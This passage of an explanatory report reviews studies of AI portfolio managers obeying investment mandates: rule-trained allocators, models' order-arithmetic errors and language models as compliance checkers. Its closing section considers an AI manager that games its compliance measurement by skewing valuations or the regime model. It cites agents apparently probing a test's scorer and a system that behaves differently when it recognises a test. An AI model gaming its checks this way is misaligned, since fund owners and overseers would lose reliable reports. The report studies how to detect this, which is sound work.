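Telling a program which regime the market was in made no difference on its own. The second program held more shares on average in a Crisis (68 percent) than in a Bull market (55 percent), the opposite of what the mandate intends. Training on the rules reversed this, and the remaining breaches were shallower, with a median depth of 4.6 percentage points compared with about 20 for the programs without rules.

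The fall from 97 percent to 4.8 percent looks less impressive when compared with the equal-weight portfolio in the fifth row. That portfolio holds 50 percent in shares, 30 in bonds and 20 in commodities, which satisfies the Bull and Bear rules. Although it never reacts to the market, it broke the mandate only on the 97 Crisis days, about 7 percent of the test. The rule-trained program was in breach on about 65 days. Roughly 24 of those were Crisis days, so it broke the mandate on about 40 days when equal weights would have complied.

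The comparison with the penalty is also incomplete, because Yıldız and colleagues tried several weights for their own method but report only one for the penalty. A heavier penalty might have prevented more breaches. Their explanation that a penalty lets a program trade compliance for return also applies partly to their own method, since $\lambda$ is finite too. However, raising $\lambda$ above about 0.05 did not noticeably reduce breaches further.

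### Training compared with enforcement from outside

The simple allocator in the last row does not learn. Each day it looks up the regime and starts from equal weights. It keeps those weights in Bull and Bear markets, and in a Crisis it sells enough shares to comply with the regime's limits. It never broke a rule, and its Sharpe ratio was higher than that of every rule-trained program.

The test covers one period and one set of funds, and excludes trading costs, so it doesn't prove that simple rules generally earn more. The rule-trained programs also learned little about which funds to prefer within each asset class, because random exploration obscured the signal from returns. But an owner choosing between these two managers would have no reason to prefer the trained one.

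Yıldız and colleagues call a runtime shield, a program that corrects a portfolio before trading, "non-negotiable" in real use, even for a program trained on the rules. They argue that the training still matters because a shield would have to change the choices of a program without it on nearly every day, so the final portfolio would reflect the shield's corrections more than the program's own choices. A rule-trained program would need correcting on about one day in 20. The argument is sensible, but they tested the program without a shield and did not measure how much the combination would gain.

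Training also gives an owner weaker assurance than a hard block does. The share of Crisis days in breach averaged 25% across the five training runs, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. A fund would deploy only one of these programs, and it could infer little from the average about how that program would behave in a crisis. The result also applies only when the program always trades its preferred portfolio. If it added random variation, as it did in training, it would break the mandate more often.

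A hard block doesn't depend on how the program was trained, so the owner can replace the program without testing its compliance from scratch. Proof-checked orders, as in the Lean-Agent Protocol, have the same advantage.

### Who decides that there is a crisis

All six rules resemble holdings-based rules because they measure only the portfolio's weights, but their thresholds depend on an estimate of the market regime. Whoever runs the estimator therefore in effect sets the limits. A fund with 60 percent in shares is well within its limits in a Bull market, 10 points over the cap in a Bear market and 30 points over in a Crisis.

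The estimator is a hidden Markov model, which treats the market as always being in one of a few unobserved states and estimates the current one from data. Yıldız and colleagues used eight indicators, including share returns, volatility and a credit measure. The states have no built-in labels, so the researchers called the one with the highest average VIX (a measure of expected share-price volatility) "Crisis". Of the other two, they called the one with the higher share returns "Bull".

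The labels are reasonable. Their rank correlation with the financial stress index from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research is 0.65. But another competent analyst could have drawn the boundaries elsewhere. Yıldız and colleagues chose between versions of the model partly by how many days each labelled as Crisis.

A manager who controlled the estimator could end a breach by changing the model, as JPMorgan did with its VaR model. Suppose a fund holds 60 percent in shares in a Bear market, where the cap is 50 percent. A revised model that labels the same market as Bull would raise the cap to 80 percent, and the fund would comply without selling anything. To prevent this, the owner could keep the model version fixed, have someone other than the manager run it, and publish each day's label before trading starts. Mexico's regulator similarly announces changes to its VaR calculation a day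 in advance.

The simple allocator's perfect compliance record also depends on how each day's regime is labeled. The allocator and the audit used the same estimator, so their labels always matched. If an independent checker's model had labeled 30 more days as Crisis, the allocator would have held 50 percent in shares on each of those days and been in breach about 2 percent of the time.

With $\lambda$ at 0.10, the rule-trained program broke the mandate more often just after a change of regime. In the first three days of a Bull market it did so on 22 percent of days, compared with 7.5 percent later on. In a Crisis the figures were 26 and 12 percent. Yıldız and colleagues attribute this to the estimator's delay in recognising a new regime. That is doubtful, because the audit used the same label that the program saw, so a late label could not by itself cause a breach. A likelier cause is that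 the program's input covers six days of data, most of which still carry the old label just after a change.

### Complying while ignoring the regime

In early experiments, the rule-trained programs held almost the same portfolio in every regime. The mandate's ranges for different regimes overlapped at that time, so one portfolio could satisfy several of them. Yıldız and colleagues call this the safe-harbour effect.

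Suppose a mandate requires 30 to 80 percent in shares in a Bull market and 0 to 40 percent in a Crisis. The drafters presumably want the manager to sell shares when a crisis begins. A fund that always holds 35 percent in shares meets both rules, and no compliance report would show that it ignores the market regime.

Yıldız and colleagues measured the effect by training programs on four sets of rules with increasing overlap. The second column shows how much of the movement between regimes each program retained.

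| Overlap between regimes | Movement retained | Days in breach |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original mandate) | 55% | 4.8% |
| Some | 46% | 4.2% |
| More | 16% | 0.33% |
| Most | 7% | 0% |

The programs with the best compliance records therefore reacted least to the market. Compliance improved partly because the rules also became looser. In a Crisis, the original mandate allowed 6.4 percent of all possible portfolios, and the most overlapping version allowed 44 percent.

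Before training anything, the owner can check for overlap by using a solver to search for a portfolio that satisfies every regime's rules. If one exists and the owner wants the fund to react to regime changes, the mandate has to explicitly require a change in holdings. For example, a rule could require the share of equities in a Crisis to be at least 10 percentage points lower than its average in the preceding Bull market. That rule still uses only holdings and the regime label, but the checker would need a record of past holdings.

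### Language models and order arithmetic

NBIM's staff use language models, which are not trained on any particular fund's mandate. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 could produce orders that obey simple rules. Each scenario gave the model cash, a list of permitted investments, the current holdings and a set of constraints. A program then checked whether the orders complied, without considering whether they would make money.

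Many of the scenarios depend on a broker's fee of $2.50 for every $1,000 of an order, or part of $1,000:

$$\text{fee}(a)=\left\lceil\frac{a}{1000}\right\rceil\times \$2.50$$

The brackets mean rounding up. The fee is $2.50 for one $900 order but $5 in total for two $450 orders, so a model that splits the cash breaks the rule against splits that raise the fee. Orders below $250 are also invalid because the fee would exceed 1 percent of the order.

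Barbieri and colleagues wrote 24 scenarios that were meant to be difficult and ran each one three times with three types of prompt.

| Prompt | GPT-5.5: valid runs | Opus 4.8: valid runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 60% | 53% |
| Rules added in prose | 58% | 57% |
| Fee arithmetic supplied | 100% | 99% |

Stating the rules in prose made no clear difference. With 72 runs per cell, changes of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance. Giving the models the results of the arithmetic eliminated nearly all the errors. Barbieri and colleagues conclude that the models failed at computation, not judgement.

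This explanation fits GPT-5.5 well. All its invalid runs with the bare prompt involved arithmetic, with 29 splits that raised the fee and 18 orders below the minimum. Opus 4.8 instead failed mostly by naming investments without giving amounts, in 30 of its 72 runs, which makes an order useless but can't take a fund over a limit.

The models also could not use a calculator or write and run a program, as an agent at a fund normally could. In the wealth-management experiment by Kurz and colleagues, the agents had calculators and reached the correct decision in every test. The low scores are best read as evidence that a language model should not do a mandate's arithmetic unaided. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models that may make fewer such mistakes, but a fund has little reason to depend on that when ordinary software can do the arithmetic.

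Barbieri and colleagues also show why an owner should not judge an AI manager by how closely it follows a reference portfolio. They built an artificial adviser that usually picked the same investments as a reference policy but split its orders, then ran it through 120 other scenarios. It agreed with the reference more closely than a rule-abiding adviser did (0.94 compared with 0.92), yet in 42 percent of its runs it matched the reference's picks and still broke a rule.

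### Language models as compliance checkers

An AI system could also do the checking. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) tested nine language models on a range of investment tasks, including 40 on monitoring constraints. In each of these 40, the model receives a portfolio of US shares and a mandate, which might cap single holdings at 5 percent and industries at 25 percent. The model has to report whether the portfolio complies, how many rules it breaks, and the result for each rule.

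The models' average score was 0.597 when they had neither instructions nor financial tools, 0.775 when they could use instructions and tested scripts prepared by people, and 0.651 when they had to write their own instructions first. These averages leave out one model that failed almost every task in the benchmark.

These scores are not the proportion of portfolios judged correctly, because the scoring gives partial credit:

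$$\text{score}=0.4\times[\text{overall verdict correct}]+0.6\times\text{share of rules judged correctly}$$

If a portfolio breaks one of five rules, a model that misses the breach and declares the portfolio compliant still scores 0.48 because it got the other four rules right, even though its answer is useless to an owner.

Models did better with prepared instructions and scripts, which supports Barbieri and colleagues' finding that software should do the calculations. Bek and colleagues found in early trials that models made small errors when copying a table of 900 covariances into another program, and these errors changed the optimal portfolio. Their scripts therefore load the numbers directly. However, the models got the instructions and scripts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

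Another task asked the models to translate a prose mandate into settings for an optimiser. The average score was 0.803 without help and 0.872 with it. These scores may overstate how well the models can write formal rules, because the scoring accepts any number within 20 percent of the correct one. A model that turned a 5 percent cap into a 5.9 percent cap would lose no points, but the optimiser would then build portfolios that break the mandate.

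The models were worse at repairing breaches than at finding them. When asked to propose trades that would bring a portfolio back within its limits, they scored 0.438 on average without help and 0.558 with it. Some mandates cannot be met by any trades. Bek and colleagues' strictest constraints for building portfolios could not be satisfied with the 30 available shares on any of the 12 dates they tried.

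### Risk limits and assets that are hard to sell

None of these studies tests an AI manager against a volatility or VaR limit. Bek and colleagues come closest, because some of their mandates limit beta, which measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market. Beta must be estimated from past returns, and their answer key uses a regression on 252 days of data. A model that used a different period could get a different beta and lose points without making a mistake. Some of the mandates also limit tracking error, but Bek and colleagues do not list it among the constraints their reference program checks.

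Yıldız and colleagues suggest extending their method to expected shortfall. Training on a risk estimate is riskier than training on a cap. A program trained on a 30 percent cap on shares can only learn to hold less than 30 percent, but one trained on a risk estimate could learn to prefer portfolios whose risk the risk model underestimates, as an optimiser does when it is given the checker's model.

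All the assets in Yıldız and colleagues' test and in Bek and colleagues' benchmark are also easy to sell and have a market price. Yıldız and colleagues assume that the program can trade any amount without moving prices. Under their mandate, a change from Bull to Crisis forces every fund to move at least 10 percent of its assets out of shares. For Norway's fund, which was worth NOK 22.7 trillion in mid-2026 according to Dagens PS, that would mean selling at least NOK 2.3 trillion of shares in a day. A large fund would need weeks or months to make such a change, so its mandate would have to specify how much it should have sold by each date.

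If the AI manager supplies the valuations of unlisted buildings or chooses the valuer, it influences the figure used to check whether it complies with a cap on property.

### A manager that tries to influence the measurement

In all three studies, the researchers' program decided whether the AI had complied, and the AI had no legitimate way to affect the inputs, such as by revising a valuation, reclassifying a company or choosing the regime model. The tests therefore measure whether a system can follow rules, and perhaps whether it tends to, but not whether it would interfere with the measurement if it could. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents in a security test seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the test's scorer worked.

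An owner could test whether a mandate's limits influence an AI manager's valuations. Suppose a mandate caps unlisted property at 7 percent of the fund and the AI manager values the property. The tester asks the manager to value the same building, with the same rents and recent nearby sales, in two funds, one with 4 percent of its assets in unlisted property and the other with 6.9 percent. The building's value should be the same in both, so if the manager consistently reports a lower value in the second fund, the cap is influencing its valuations.

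Plosser and Santos used this method on banks and found that they reported lower risk for the same borrower when they were short of capital. With an AI portfolio manager, a tester could run the test hundreds of times in an afternoon and vary the distance to the cap, which nobody can do with a bank. The test could still miss a system that recognises it and behaves differently in real use. The tester would have to draw cases from the fund's ordinary work and mix them with genuine valuations, so that the system could not easily tell which were tests.
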